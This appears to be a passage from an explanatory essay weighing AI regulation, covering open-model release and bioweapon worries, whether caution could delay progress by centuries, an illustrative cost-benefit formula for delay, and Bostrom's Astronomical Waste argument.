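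The strongest reply to Howard concerns the open release of models. Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that a model able to help discover drugs might also help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon, and asked whether such a model should be open-source (testimony on openparliament.ca). Rules about uses are hard to enforce against a person running a downloaded model in private. Some rule about release may be necessary even if established companies would welcome it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted in 2023 that some challengers to those companies were also asking the government to intervene.

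### Would over-regulation cost centuries?

The claim about centuries in the episode's title is about how much would be lost through caution. It could be true even if AI might kill everyone, and a large enough loss could justify taking a risk.

Both sides accept that delaying AI has downsides. Bourgon said on Clearer Thinking that almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people applying their intelligence to technology. He thinks a superintelligence that people could steer would bring otherwise impossible abundance. The two sides disagree about how much a delay would improve safety.

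A simple calculation, made up as an illustration and not taken from Jacks or his critics, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that every year of a good future has equal value, that *T* such years are at stake, and that a delay of *D* years lowers the probability of extinction by *r*. The delay costs *D* years and saves, on average, *r* × *T* years. It is therefore worthwhile when

*r* × *T* > *D*

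For someone who counts only the next 40 years, perhaps their own remaining lifetime, a five-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 12.5 percentage points (5/40 = 0.125), which is a large reduction for such a short delay. For someone who counts the next 10,000 years, a 200-year delay needs to lower the risk by only 2 points. So Jacks could be right that over-regulation would delay progress by centuries and still be wrong that the delay wouldn't be worthwhile.

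The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of this reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the galaxy by more than ten million years. He argued that every second of delay prevents an enormous number of possible lives, which seems to favor acceleration, but that safety matters more because galaxies last for billions of years. The many people who reject his utilitarian view that possible future lives count as much as present ones will find Jacks's position easier to defend.

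The formula makes delay look worse than it is by counting a year of delay as a year lost entirely, although people would go on living tolerable lives in the meantime. It also makes delay look better than it is by leaving out some of the harms. Some people would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and a war or pandemic that AI could have helped prevent might happen first. Enforcing a long halt might also require the kind of concentrated power that Howard and Verdon fear, and a lasting tyranny could spoil the future even if humanity survived.

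Most of the dispute is about *r*. A pause reduces the risk only if people use the time to learn something that makes AI safer. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that more capable AI can itself speed up safety research, in which case stopping its development would waste part of the delay. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, has a related worry that early rules would lock in mistakes through agencies that industry has captured. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive". Ball holds this view even though he expects superintelligence within 20 years and takes the danger of AI-designed bioweapons seriously.

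A delay of centuries is also hard to imagine in practice, because any country that declined to join could keep developing AI, so the rules would have to hold nearly everywhere for many generations. Laws like those of California and New York, which require documents and incident reports from the largest companies, are far too limited to cause such a delay. Yudkowsky's treaty might cause one if governments kept to it. The claim about centuries makes most sense as an objection to a permanent global halt.
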